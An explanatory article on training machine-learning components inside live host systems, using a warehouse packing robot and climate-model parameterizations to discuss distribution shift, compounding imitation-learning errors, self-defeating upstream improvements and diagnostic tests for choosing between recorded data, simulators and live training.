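# Training a machine component inside a working system, and whether it still works once the human is removed

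## What it means to train a component inside a working system

Most machine-learning models are components of larger systems, such as a speech recogniser in a transcription service or a control program in a robot. Engineers can train a component on stored data, in a copy of the system it will join, or in the real system while people still work there. In the real system, the component learns from the kind of inputs it will have to handle. But the plan is often to remove the people later, and some of those inputs would be different without them.

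One example is a robot arm that packs boxes in a warehouse. A conveyor brings the goods, a camera films the bench from above, and a learned control program turns each camera image into the arm's next movement. When the arm is about to crush a bottle or is stuck against the side of a carton, a standby operator takes the controls, fixes the problem and returns control to the program. The example is fairly realistic, since Physical Intelligence, a company that builds models for robots, shows videos from live deployments in which its partner Ultra packages real customer orders.

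The learned control program is the *component*. Roboticists call it a policy, meaning a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation. The *host system* is everything the component works with, including the gripper, the conveyor, the ordinary code that caps the arm's speed, and the operator. The operator belongs to it because she, like the conveyor, affects what the camera records next. The same division works for software. If the component is a language model that plans and carries out office tasks, its host system includes the harness (the software that gives the model tools, instructions and context), the users, and whoever approves the model's actions.

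Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, write the arrangement with the operator as one formula. Let $s_t$ be the situation at time $t$, $\pi_R$ the robot's policy and $\pi_H$ the human's, which nobody has written down but which her actions express. Let $I_H(s_t)$ equal 1 when she intervenes and 0 when she does not. The human and the robot together then follow a policy $\pi$, which gives each possible action $a$ the probability

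$$\pi(a \mid s_t) = \begin{cases} \pi_H(a \mid s_t) & \text{if } I_H(s_t) = 1, \\ \pi_R(a \mid s_t) & \text{if } I_H(s_t) = 0. \end{cases}$$

A *takeover* is a moment when $I_H = 1$. The warehouse manager who counts boxes per hour measures the team, $\pi$, but if she sends the operator home, she gets only $\pi_R$.

### Where the data come from

In *isolated training*, the component learns from a fixed dataset without a running host system. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a strict version for reinforcement learning, where a policy learns to collect as much reward as it can. Another policy gathers the data once, the data doesn't change during training, and the learner doesn't act in the environment until training ends. The arm, for example, could train on a month of recordings of people packing boxes by remote control on a bench in another building.

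A *replica* is a simulated or sandboxed copy of the host system. In a simulation, the arm can try movements and observe their simulated results. Levine and colleagues describe training a policy in simulation and then moving it to the real world as a popular approach in robotics and autonomous driving. The copy can be wrong in ways its makers overlook. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of a deep-learning textbook, describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine. The engine drew every roadside with the same texture, and the detector learned to look for that texture, so it was useless in a real car.

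*Live training* trains a component on the inputs it receives and the effects it has in the real, running host system. The arm packs real orders at its usual bench, and the record of that work becomes its training data. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot data, calls the supervised form "human-in-the-loop enhancement". While the policy runs, a person steps in at the difficult points and records corrective actions.

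These settings differ in whether the component's outputs affect its later inputs. In a *closed loop* they do, so if the arm sets a bottle down crooked, the next image shows a crooked bottle. In an *open loop* they do not. Playing back a recording is an open loop, even if the recording is lifelike and comes from the real warehouse, because the next image is the one that was recorded, no matter what the component would have done.

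Researchers on self-driving cars use "open-loop" and "closed-loop" for tests as well as training. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an open-loop test as one that compares a planner's output with what an expert driver did, without considering the output's effect on the car or other traffic. *Hydra-NeXt* (2025), which is about open-loop training and closed-loop driving, defines a closed-loop environment by real-time feedback between actions and surroundings, usually through a simulator. Control engineers use the terms differently. They call a boiler on a timer open-loop because the timer doesn't respond to the room's temperature, and a boiler on a thermostat closed-loop because the thermostat does. An engineer could therefore correctly call the arm's controller closed-loop, since it reads a camera, while a machine-learning researcher correctly calls its training open-loop.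 The question of transfer concerns the machine-learning sense.

The operator at the packing bench is also part of the loop. Liu and colleagues expect people to change their decisions about when to intervene as the robot's behavior changes, so the operator may become more relaxed as the arm improves.

*On-policy data* are data that the current version of the component produced by running. Today's packing counts, but last month's packing by an earlier version does not, even at the same bench. An operator complicates this because the actions are hers while she has the controls. Careful developers therefore keep a *provenance label*, a record of whether the human or the component produced each action. Liu and colleagues label every step as a demonstration, a robot action or an intervention. But the label doesn't show who created the situation in which the action was taken. After the operator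 has straightened the crooked bottle and handed back control, the arm's next movement is labelled "robot" even though she tidied the box in front of it. Data from a supervised bench can therefore be on-policy for the operator and arm together but not for the arm alone.

### Live data without continual updating

"Live" describes where the training data come from, and live training doesn't require continual updates to the component's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Suppose the arm packs from Monday to Saturday with frozen weights while a computer records everything. On Sunday engineers retrain it on the week's record, and on Monday they install the new version. This is live training, even though the arm never learned while it was packing.

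In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) retrain between rounds of supervised deployment and hold the weights fixed within each round. They say that physical work favors a stable policy over one that keeps changing as it explores, and that fixed weights let them attribute all of a round's successes and failures to a single version. In Liu and colleagues' system, the robot works with the best policy so far while a computer trains the next one on data already collected. Weights can also change without any live training, as they would if a supplier sent a robot arm nightly updates computed from recordings made in another warehouse.

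The word "batch" has two meanings here. Levine and colleagues use "batch reinforcement learning" as another name for learning from a fixed dataset. The term can also mean repeated rounds that still gather new data, as in the "batch-online" method of Ankile and colleagues. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis, avoids the term because of this second meaning. The Sunday retraining differs from isolated training because its data come from this arm working at this bench, and next week's data will come from the new version, even though the retraining itself uses only a file on a disk, with no robot running.

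Training and deployment are also hard to separate at the packing bench. Training usually means the phase in which weights change, mistakes do little harm and the engineers know the data. In deployment, the weights are normally fixed, mistakes do more harm and unexpected situations arise. At the bench, the weights change every Sunday for as long as the warehouse wants, but any bottle broken, even on the first day, belongs to a customer. How much harm a mistake does also depends more on the host system than on the component. *From Models to Systems*, a textbook chapter on software with learned parts, gives the example of a toaster in which a model picks the toasting time. The model will sometimes pick badly, but a thermal fuse keeps a burnt slice from starting a kitchen fire. The arm's speed cap and the operator limit harm in a similar way.

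Inputs can also be more or less foreseeable. Engineers can look through a dataset before they use it, but not through orders that haven't arrived yet. Inputs can also change during training because the arm improves. Once it reliably fills the bottom layer of a carton, it starts to encounter half-full cartons, which it never used to reach. So a listener learns little from hearing that "the arm is still in training". It would be better to say whether the weights are changing, who bears the consequences of a mistake, and how well anyone can predict what will come down the conveyor.

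### Covariate, label and concept shift

An *input distribution* is how often a component receives each kind of input in a given setting. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a component learned from and the data it receives in use. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found that researchers used different names for the same shift and the same name for different shifts, and proposed a set of definitions. If $x$ is the input and $y$ is the right answer, a shift occurs whenever $P_{\text{train}}(x,y) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x,y)$, where $P_{\text{train}}$ and $P_{\text{use}}$ are the joint distributions of $x$ and $y$ in training and in use.

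One small job for the arm's component can illustrate the main types. The component classifies the item in an image $x$ as sturdy or fragile, $y$, which determines how hard the arm grips.

- *Covariate shift*: $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ does not. The warehouse replaces its white lamps with yellow ones. Every image looks different, and a vase is still fragile.
- *Label shift* (Moreno-Torres and colleagues say "prior probability shift"): $P(y)$ changes and $P(x \mid y)$ does not. In December the share of fragile goods rises from one in twenty to one in four, while fragile goods look as they always did.
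- *Concept shift*: $P(y \mid x)$ changes and $P(x)$ does not. Customers complain about dented tins, so the warehouse starts to treat tins as fragile. The tins and their images are the same as before, and the old answer is now wrong.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues define the first two more strictly. They reserve "covariate shift" for problems in which the input determines the answer, and "label shift" for problems in which the answer determines the input, as a disease determines its symptoms. They also distinguish the causes of a shift from its type. For example, if an engineer records only the tidy hours of the day, the biased sample will cause a shift of one type or another.

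Real changes can fall between the types. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists hardware and software faults in the surrounding platform among the sources of covariate shift. A smeared camera lens fits that description, but a bent camera bracket fits it badly because it changes both the images and the correct movement for a given image, since the same image now corresponds to a different bottle position. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases in which both parts change because they considered them rarer than the others and impossible to solve at the time.

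All these definitions come from classification, where the classifier's answers usually don't affect which inputs arrive. In a closed loop, changing the policy changes the inputs, even if every lamp and bottle in the warehouse stays the same. A small mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations, and from there to more mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) uses $d_\pi$ for the average distribution of situations that policy $\pi$ meets when it is the one acting. In a complex system nobody can calculate $d_\pi$ in advance, so one has to run $\pi$ and observe which situations arise.

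### Three input distributions and two gaps

Three input distributions matter for the packing arm. The first, $d_{\text{data}}$, is the distribution of inputs in the isolated dataset, here the month of recordings from the other building. The second, $d_{\text{team}}$, is the distribution of inputs at the live bench while the operator is there. The third, $d_{\text{solo}}$, is the distribution at the same bench after she has gone.

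People who ask whether a trained component "transfers" may be asking either of two questions. The first is whether an arm that does well on the recordings will do well at the live bench with the operator beside it. This concerns the gap between $d_{\text{data}}$ and $d_{\text{team}}$, where the room, the goods and the hands on the controls may all differ. The second is whether an arm that does well beside the operator will do well alone. This concerns the gap between $d_{\text{team}}$ and $d_{\text{solo}}$, where the room and the goods can be identical.

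A made-up example shows how large the second gap can be. Suppose a carton takes twenty bottles, each placement has an independent 2% chance of leaving the bottle leaning, and the operator always straightens it before the arm fetches the next one. With her there, the arm never has to fit a bottle in beside a leaning one. Without her, if the arm leaves leaning bottles as they are, it would face that situation in about 32% of cartons, since the chance that at least one of the first nineteen bottles leans is $1 - 0.98^{19}$.

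More supervised data will not fix this. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes the textbook correction for covariate shift, which is to weight each training example by how much more common its input is in use than in training. This correction requires that every input that occurs in use had some chance of occurring in training. If an input had no such chance, its weight would have to be infinite, and there would be no training example to weight.

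Liu and colleagues use both distributions in their objectives. They aim to maximize the robot policy's reward, averaged over runs of $\pi_R$ alone, and to keep interventions low, averaged over the situations that the team's policy $\pi$ brings about. A falling takeover rate is therefore a fact about $d_{\text{team}}$. The two policies act alike and the two distributions coincide only if takeovers stop altogether in every situation the team reaches.

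Even that assumes the operator did nothing except take over. In the work of Ankile and colleagues, she may intervene in some episodes of each round. The other episodes measure the policy and are *no-takeover tests*, trials in which no human may correct or rescue the component. She still sets out the objects at the start of both kinds of episode, so a warehouse that plans to run without an operator would need another way to get that done.

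The three distributions are not successive stages, so an arm can prepare to work unattended without first training on the supervised bench. It can practice alone from the start on a simulated bench with no operator, though the simulation may misrepresent friction or cardboard. Recordings from an unattended arm at another site might resemble $d_{\text{solo}}$ more closely than any data from the supervised bench. Live training beside the operator draws its examples from $d_{\text{team}}$, so it can completely close the gap between the recordings and the supervised bench and still leave the arm with no practice at packing around a leaning bottle.

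## Finding out whether a component needs the whole system to learn from

Live training takes an operator's time and breaks some bottles, while engineers can reuse a month of recordings with almost no effort. So it makes sense to find out first whether the recordings would be enough. They probably are for some components. One likely example is the classifier that labels items sturdy or fragile, because its labels don't affect which item the conveyor brings next.

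A component that scores well on recordings can still fail in its host system. One cause is feedback, where the component's errors create inputs that the recordings lack. Another is coupling, where other parts of the system depend on the particular errors of an older version. The two causes need different remedies, but both can appear as the same drop in boxes per hour.

### How small errors add up over a long task

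Suppose the arm's control program learns by *imitation* (also called behavior cloning), which is supervised learning on what a demonstrator did in each situation. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the learned policy's loss can grow with the square of the task's length, because the policy influences its own later inputs.

Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (complete failure). Let $\pi^*$ be the demonstrator's policy, $\pi$ the learned policy and $J$ the expected total cost of a run. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the chance that $\pi$ disagrees with the demonstrator at step $t$ *in the situations that the demonstrator reaches*, and let $\epsilon$ be its average over the $T$ steps. $\epsilon$ can be measured on held-out recordings.

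Now start both policies from the same situation and give them the same luck. Until they first disagree, they have done exactly the same things, so the learner is still in a situation that the recordings cover. The chance that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$. After that, the recordings give no information about how the learner will behave, so the derivation assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at each of the $T-t+1$ steps that are left. Adding this up gives

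$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; T^2\epsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps over which a mistake can keep adding to the loss. In *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, Syed and Schapire get the same quadratic form by counting whole runs. At most a fraction $T\epsilon$ of runs contain a disagreement, and no run can lose more than $T$.

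Some numbers make this more concrete. Suppose the arm has a 1% chance of slipping at each step, a carton takes 100 steps, and a slip ruins everything that follows. Then the arm is in failure at step $t$ with probability $1-0.99^t$, and the expected number of steps in failure is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^t\right)\approx 37.$$

If the arm recovers immediately from every slip, the expected number is $100 \times 0.01 = 1$. A test on recordings would give 99% accuracy in both cases.

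The quadratic growth is clearest in short tasks. Without recovery, 10 steps give about 0.53 expected steps in failure and 20 steps give about 1.97, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. In long tasks, most runs have already failed, so the loss grows only roughly in proportion to task length. The bound $T^2\epsilon$ is useless by then, because at 100 steps it equals 100, the length of the whole run.

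Real problems can come fairly close to this. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example from Kääriäinen (2006), in which a predictor has error rate $\epsilon$ when it receives the correct previous output, but must then work from its own outputs. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes, while someone looking only at the error rate would predict 1.

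Ross and colleagues also give a bound for tasks where mistakes can be repaired. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator acts from then on. The extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, which grows in proportion to the length of the task if $u$ stays small. For example, $u$ is small if the worst mistake leaves a bottle leaning that a person could straighten in a few seconds, and large if a mistake can smash a bottle inside the carton.

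But in this bound $\epsilon$ is instead the learner's error rate in the situations that the *learner* reaches, which recordings of the demonstrator don't measure. Mistakes being easy to repair is therefore a reason for optimism only if the component has learned to repair them. This is why Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, collects the demonstrator's answers in situations that the learner has reached.

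### When plain imitation avoids the penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the gap between interactive training and training on recordings is smaller than people thought. For years many researchers had taken the quadratic bound as a reason to prefer interactive training. The paper studies imitation with the *logarithmic loss*, which penalizes a policy by $\log(1/p)$ when it gave probability $p$ to the action the demonstrator took. Language models learn to predict text with the same loss.

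Let $n$ be the number of recorded runs, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies the learner chooses among, and $R$ the most reward that a whole run can earn. For a deterministic demonstrator, Foster and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner falls short of the demonstrator by no more than

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The length of the task, $T$, does not appear directly in the formula. If the arm earns one point for a finished carton, $R=1$ and a longer task needs no more recordings, as long as $|\Pi|$ stays the same. If it can earn a point at every step, $R=T$ and the loss grows linearly with $T$.

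The proof counts whole runs, and bounds the learner's loss by $R$ times the chance that a run contains any disagreement between the learner and the demonstrator. With a deterministic demonstrator, this chance is the same whichever of them is in control, because the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement. The recordings therefore measure the relevant quantity, and moving from the demonstrator's situations to the learner's adds nothing to the bound. Training with the logarithmic loss then makes the chance of a disagreement shrink in proportion to $1/n$.

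This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, whose quadratic bound applies to a component with a known error rate. Foster and colleagues' bound concerns how good a component can get from a given number of recorded runs. The worked example above holds the slip rate at 1% as the task gets longer, so about 63% of runs contain a slip by step 100. If the number of recorded runs is fixed instead, and the same rule governs every step, longer recordings contain more evidence about that rule, so the slip rate need not stay at 1%.

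Foster and colleagues' result depends on some assumptions that a warehouse could easily violate:

- *The learner can represent the demonstrator's policy.* This fails if, say, the operator reacts to the sound of cracking glass and the arm has only a camera. Foster and colleagues give some guarantees for this case but leave a thorough study to others. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) takes it up, using interactive methods that let the learner train on situations it reaches itself.
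- *The steps share one set of parameters.* If the learner needs a separate rule for each step, the quadratic growth comes back when every step carries reward, and interactive training can help again. Nearly all practical systems do share parameters.
- *The demonstrator is deterministic.* When she varies her actions at random and every step carries reward, the number of recordings needed can grow with $T^2$ even if everything else is favorable. Interactive training does not remove this cost in general.

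Foster and colleagues also prove that, under these assumptions, no interactive method can beat imitation from recordings across all classes of policy. This is probably the best theoretical argument for isolated training, and their experiments are consistent with it. When they trained imitators for a simulated walking robot and for the Atari game BeamRider, the gap between imitator and expert did not grow with the length of the runs, and in BeamRider it shrank slightly. Results on text generation were more mixed, though length mostly made little difference there too.

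### Why continuous actions can make it much worse

A robot arm sends its motors numbers that can take any value in a range, rather than choosing from a short list of actions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in this setting errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that looks easy to control.

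They assume that the demonstrator's policy is smooth and deterministic, and that the system is *stable*, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially, whether the demonstrator is steering or nobody is. They then construct a family of such problems in which the learner can reduce its error on the demonstrator's data to some $\epsilon_n$, which shrinks as the number of recordings $n$ grows. For any smooth, deterministic learner, there is at least one problem in the family where its error in use over $T$ steps is at least about $1.05^T\epsilon_n$, up to a ceiling and leaving out constants. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. This holds whichever algorithm produced the policy, including offline reinforcement learning, as long as it learned only from the recordings.

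A simplified example of theirs, with a single number, explains why. Let $x_t$ be how far the arm has drifted from its intended path and $u_t$ the correction it applies, with

$$x_{t+1} = \xi\rho\, x_t + u_t,$$

where $\rho$ is a known number greater than 1 and $\xi$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, but the learner doesn't know which. If the demonstrator never drifts, every recording has $x_t = 0$ and contains no information about $\xi$. Near the path, a smooth policy acts roughly like $u_t = kx_t$ for some $k$. Each step then multiplies the drift by $k+\rho$ in one possible world and by $k-\rho$ in the other. Whatever $k$ the learner chooses, the larger of these has size $\rho + |k|$, which is more than 1. In one of the two worlds, then, a tiny drift keeps growing. It is a bit like learning to steer a boat from films of a helmsman who never leaves the channel, without finding out which way the tiller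 turns the boat.

In this small example the system also drifts away if left alone. The main construction uses more dimensions and stays stable if left alone, but to match the demonstrator where she gave data, the learner still has to respond in a way that makes one of the possible systems unstable. If the system can be unstable without control, the factor becomes $2^T$, which passes a million after 20 steps. No choice of policy avoids this with recordings alone.

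The apparent contradiction between the results of Foster and colleagues and those of Simchowitz and colleagues comes down to whether the learner can match the demonstrator *exactly*. The assumptions listed above don't explain it, because the bad cases also have a deterministic demonstrator, a single rule for every step and a learner that can represent it. A good learner choosing among a few discrete actions picks the same one as the demonstrator almost every time, but with continuous actions it can get very close and still be slightly off at every step. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of a smooth function that a learner can estimate to within about $1/n$ but whose exact value it gets wrong essentially always. If every near miss counts as a disagreement, then $\epsilon = 1$ and both the quadratic bound and the bound based on whole runs guarantee nothing. If near misses don't count,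 neither proof rules out that they will grow.

Errors compound only to a limited extent in ordinary imitation if the demonstrations are varied enough to show how the human corrects small deviations. Adding small random disturbances while the human works can produce such data in some systems. An engineer who knew the system's dynamics could also restrict training to policies that keep the system stable. Another option is *action chunking*, in which the policy outputs several actions to be carried out in a row before it receives a new observation, so errors have fewer chances to feed back.

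Simchowitz and colleagues tested several methods on their hard system. As training went on, ordinary imitation improved on held-out data but performed worse in actual runs. Random motor commands ended up doing better than any of the learned policies, since the system settles by itself unless it is consistently pushed the wrong way. Using chunks of four or eight actions avoided the exponential growth in error.

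But they built that system to be difficult, so a typical robot may not behave this way. The simulated walker in Foster and colleagues' experiments also has continuous actions, and longer runs did not hurt its performance. Theory alone therefore can't settle whether the packing arm will have this problem, and neither can a falling error on the recordings.

### When a better component makes the system worse

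Errors can also cause trouble without any loop, because other parts of the system take the component's output as input. If an old camera model always reported bottles a centimetre too far left, someone may have set the gripper to reach a centimetre to the right of the reported position. Switching to a correct camera model would then make the arm miss.

Engineers can easily fix that case by adjusting the gripper again. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) study a harder one in *Fixes That Fail*, where one model $v$ passes its output to a downstream model $w$. Engineers replace $v$ with a version $v'$ that has a lower error on its own test, and $w$ does worse on its test even after they retrain it on the new outputs. The paper's term for this is a *self-defeating improvement*.

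To find the cause, Wu and colleagues split the downstream model's excess error into parts. Let $w^*$ be the best possible solution to the downstream task, $w^\dagger$ the best possible model that has to work from $v$'s output, $w^\dagger_{\mathcal H}$ the best such model of the kind the engineers are using, and $w$ the model they actually got from training. Writing $\ell$ for the error, the expected excess is

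$$\underbrace{\ell(w^\dagger\!\circ v)-\ell(w^*)}_{\text{upstream error}}+\underbrace{\ell(w^\dagger_{\mathcal H}\!\circ v)-\ell(w^\dagger\!\circ v)}_{\text{downstream approximation error}}+\underbrace{\ell(w\circ v)-\ell(w^\dagger_{\mathcal H}\!\circ v)}_{\text{downstream estimation error}}.$$

If the system gets worse, at least one of these terms must have gone up.

The *upstream error* rises when the new output has lost information that the downstream task needs. For example, a model that separates cats from dogs may improve by representing all dogs alike, but a second model can't then use that representation to distinguish dog breeds. The *downstream approximation error* rises when the new output is better but the downstream model is too simple to use it, as when a linear classifier receives classes that no straight line separates. The *downstream estimation error* rises when the downstream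 model could use the new output but has too few training examples to learn how.

If there are two upstream models, their errors may also have cancelled out, so that correcting one removes information the downstream model relied on. Or the improved model may start to always give the same output as the other, so that having both no longer gives the downstream model any extra information.

Wu and colleagues then looked for the effect in a system like one a self-driving car might use. A depth model compares the images from two cameras and estimates each pixel's *disparity*, its shift between the two images, which is larger for nearer objects. A fixed program turns the disparities into a cloud of 3D points, and separate detectors look for cars and pedestrians in it. The old depth model was trained with a loss on errors in depth, and the new one with a loss on errors in disparity. This change lowered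 the average disparity error on the test from 1.28 to 1.21.

They retrained two types of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on each depth model's output. The scores below are average precision in 3D, which ranges from 0 to 100 and penalizes missed objects and false alarms. The last column uses the true disparities instead of a model's estimates.

| Detector | Old depth model | New depth model | True disparities |
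|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN trained only on near ones | 30.53 | 34.20 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet trained only on near ones | 44.10 | 46.14 | 62.16 |

Both car detectors lost about one point. The drop is small, but scores also fell for both when Wu and colleagues used a bird's-eye view. They attribute this to the new loss rewarding accuracy on near objects at the expense of distant ones, when most cars are fairly far away. This would be a rise in upstream error.

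The pedestrian result is more surprising, because the test counts only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new depth model is *more* accurate. One detector still lost almost seven points, while the other stayed level in 3D and lost about two points in the bird's-eye view. Wu and colleagues suspected that training on distant pedestrians, whose points had become noisier, had harmed what the detectors learned about near ones. When they left pedestrians beyond 20 metres out of the training data, the new depth model beat the old one with both detectors. This is good evidence for their explanation, though Point-RCNN's score of 34.20 was still slightly below the 34.42 it had reached with the old depth model and all the training data.

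The detectors did far better with the true disparities, so upstream accuracy matters. The harm from the remaining errors depends on where they are. Training the depth model jointly with the detectors might move the errors to less harmful places, but Wu and colleagues note that this is often impractical, for instance when another company supplies one of the models, and that the best depth model may differ between detectors.

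A person can be coupled to a component in the same way. Wu and colleagues cite 2019 work by Bansal and others on people who do worse with a machine-learning system after it is improved. The operator at the packing bench has probably learned which bottles the arm tends to drop. If a new version drops fewer bottles, but different ones, she might be looking in the wrong place.

### A diagnostic procedure

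Before testing for either mechanism, engineers should rule out ordinary bad training. Lecture slides on learned steering from the University of Toronto do this with two observations. The network wasn't too small, since even a simple linear policy could do the job, and it hadn't merely memorized the examples, since its error on held-out data was close to its training error. If a component passes such checks and still fails in its host, feedback and coupling are the likely causes. Three experiments can help tell them apart.

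**One test is to swap in a more accurate component and measure the system.** The test should count boxes packed or pedestrians found, because the component's own score is in doubt. It also helps to try a near-perfect version, as Wu and colleagues did with the true disparities. For the sturdy-or-fragile classifier, a person could type in the right labels for an afternoon. If the system improves along with the component, the component's own score is a fair guide, and training it further in isolation will probably help.

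If the system gets worse, the next step is to retrain or readjust the downstream parts and measure again. If performance recovers, those parts had adapted to the old errors. If it does not, engineers can break the errors down by distance, type of item or whatever else matters downstream, and change the component's training loss or the downstream training data accordingly. None of this requires the component to learn in the live system. Recorded inputs are often enough, because this kind of coupling exists even when the system's outputs do not affect its later inputs. The first comparison is best done on recorded inputs anyway, because changing the component in a live run also changes which inputs arrive, making it hard to tell which change affected the results.

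**Engineers can perturb the component's outputs and see whether its later inputs change.** They add a small error to one of its actions, let it continue, and compare its inputs over the following steps with those from an undisturbed run. A simulator can repeat the same run exactly with and without the error. Real hardware requires many runs of each kind, because runs vary even without the error.

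If later inputs don't change, the component is working in an open loop and the quadratic penalty can't arise. If they change but return to normal within a few steps, the loop is closed but each error does little harm. If the difference persists or grows, the component will need to learn from situations that its own errors create.

This test can mislead unless three conditions are met. The learned component has to be in control after the nudge, because Simchowitz and colleagues' examples are stable with no one steering or with the demonstrator steering, and become unstable only when the learner steers. The nudges should match the component's real errors in size and direction, since a system can recover from most disturbances and still amplify a particular one. And the operator must not intervene during the comparison, or her corrections may be what returns the inputs to normal. Since she can't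 step in to prevent damage, the test should be run on a replica or with unbreakable dummy bottles.

**Comparing errors early and late in a run shows whether they accumulate.** In the example with a 1% slip rate and no recovery, the arm has failed in 1% of runs at the first step, about 39% by step 50 and about 63% by step 100. With immediate recovery, the failure rate stays at 1% throughout. After five steps the rates are 5% and 1%, a difference that a short demonstration could easily miss, so the trial runs need to be as long as the real task.

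Late steps may be harder in themselves, since the last bottle has to fit into a nearly full carton. To check for this, engineers can measure the component's error at the same step numbers on the demonstrator's recordings. If errors rise late both in the recordings and in the component's own runs, the task is getting harder, and more recordings of nearly full cartons may help. If they rise only in the component's own runs, feedback is the likely cause. Engineers also need to count runs that stop at the first failure, or the late steps will include only the runs that went well.

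Training a component in isolation is enough if improving its isolated score also improves the system, disturbances fade quickly while it is in control, and its errors late in full-length runs are about as rare as its errors on the recordings. A component whose outputs affect its later inputs can still meet these conditions if it reliably recovers from its mistakes. If disturbances persist, the component needs practice in situations its own actions have produced, either in a replica or in the live system.

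## Choosing between a fixed dataset, a replica and the live system

A component that needs practice with its own mistakes can still learn some things in other ways. The packing arm could learn what bottles look like from recordings, practice recovering from slips in a simulator, and finish its training at the live bench. So engineers mostly have to decide how much of the training to do in each setting.

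### What each setting offers

In isolated training, engineers can train a hundred versions of the arm's control program on the same recordings without breaking a bottle. The results are also repeatable. If two versions score differently on the same recordings, the difference comes from the versions. At the live bench, a version tested on Tuesday may score lower than one tested on Monday because Tuesday's orders were harder. Many people can also work on the same dataset at once. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which about 700 teams submitted more than 10,000 sets of predictions for one climate dataset in three months.

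Engineers can also add rare cases to a fixed dataset. A cracked bottle might turn up in a warehouse only once a month, but engineers can include a thousand pictures of cracked bottles in the dataset. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, give the example of a driving simulator that produced labelled images of rare street objects such as fire hydrants. Training on a fixed set of such images is still isolated training, even though a simulator generated them.

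Faults are also easier to trace with a fixed dataset. If the classifier labels a vase as sturdy, an engineer can look at the image, run it through the classifier again and search the training data for similar vases. At the live bench, a dropped bottle might result from a bad placement twenty steps earlier or from a worn gripper.

A component trained in isolation may also be usable in several host systems. *Beyond the Training Data* (2025) describes a component for clouds and convection that was trained on one climate model's data but built for another model, ICON. The dataset combined heating from convection and radiation, so, as Lin and colleagues note, the developers had to estimate the radiation part separately and subtract it.

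Language models are probably the largest example of isolated training that transfers. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge fixed dataset. Developers then build the same model into chatbots, translation services and programming tools. This shows that a component can learn a great deal in isolation that is useful in hosts nobody had in mind when collecting the data. It doesn't prove that isolated training is enough by itself, because developers usually train the model further before building it into these hosts.

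A replica adds a closed loop, so the arm can drop ten thousand simulated bottles and see what happens after each one without breaking any real ones. But Liu and David list friction, air resistance, changes in light, noise and sensor delays among the things simulators often leave out.

One remedy is *domain randomization*, which varies the simulator's settings during training instead of trying to set each one exactly. Liu and David describe how OpenAI trained a control policy for a robotic hand while varying the size, mass and friction of simulated objects, and the policy then worked on the physical hand. Randomization presumably helps most when the real values fall within the simulated range, but it can't help with anything the simulator leaves out. People are especially hard to copy, and the simulated users that usually stand in for them in software have their own weaknesses.

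Only the live system is certain to contain everything that matters there, including things nobody thought to simulate. But live training is slow, its errors have real consequences, and engineers can't produce a particular case, such as a cracked bottle, whenever they need one.

### Why climate models are a useful test

These choices would be hard to compare fairly at the packing bench, because the operator would respond differently to each version of the arm. This problem doesn't arise in climate models and other fluid simulations.

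A climate model divides the atmosphere into columns that are usually much too wide to show individual clouds. In the model that Lin and colleagues used, the columns are about 11.5 degrees across, or well over 1,000 kilometres at the equator. The model therefore needs a separate scheme, called a *parameterization*, to estimate how the clouds in a column change its average temperature and moisture. A neural network can do this instead, in which case it is the component and the rest of the climate model is its host. The network's output changes the column's temperature and moisture, which are among the network's inputs at the next step, so the two form a closed loop without a human in it.

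The host is also a computer program, so engineers can run an exact copy of it during training. If a component does better after training in the loop, the loop is the likely reason, since the copy has no inaccuracies that could affect the comparison. But because the copy is exact, these experiments can't show how well a component would do after training in an inaccurate replica.

Researchers in this field call isolated training "offline" or "a priori", and training that runs the host "online" or "a posteriori" (*coupled training* here). In weather forecasting, "online" can also mean updating a model as new observations arrive. Farchi, Chrust and colleagues (2026) point out in *Batched NN 4D-Var* that one of their methods is online in the first sense and offline in the second, because it runs the forecast model during training but works through stored observations in random order.

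### Training on one step or on many

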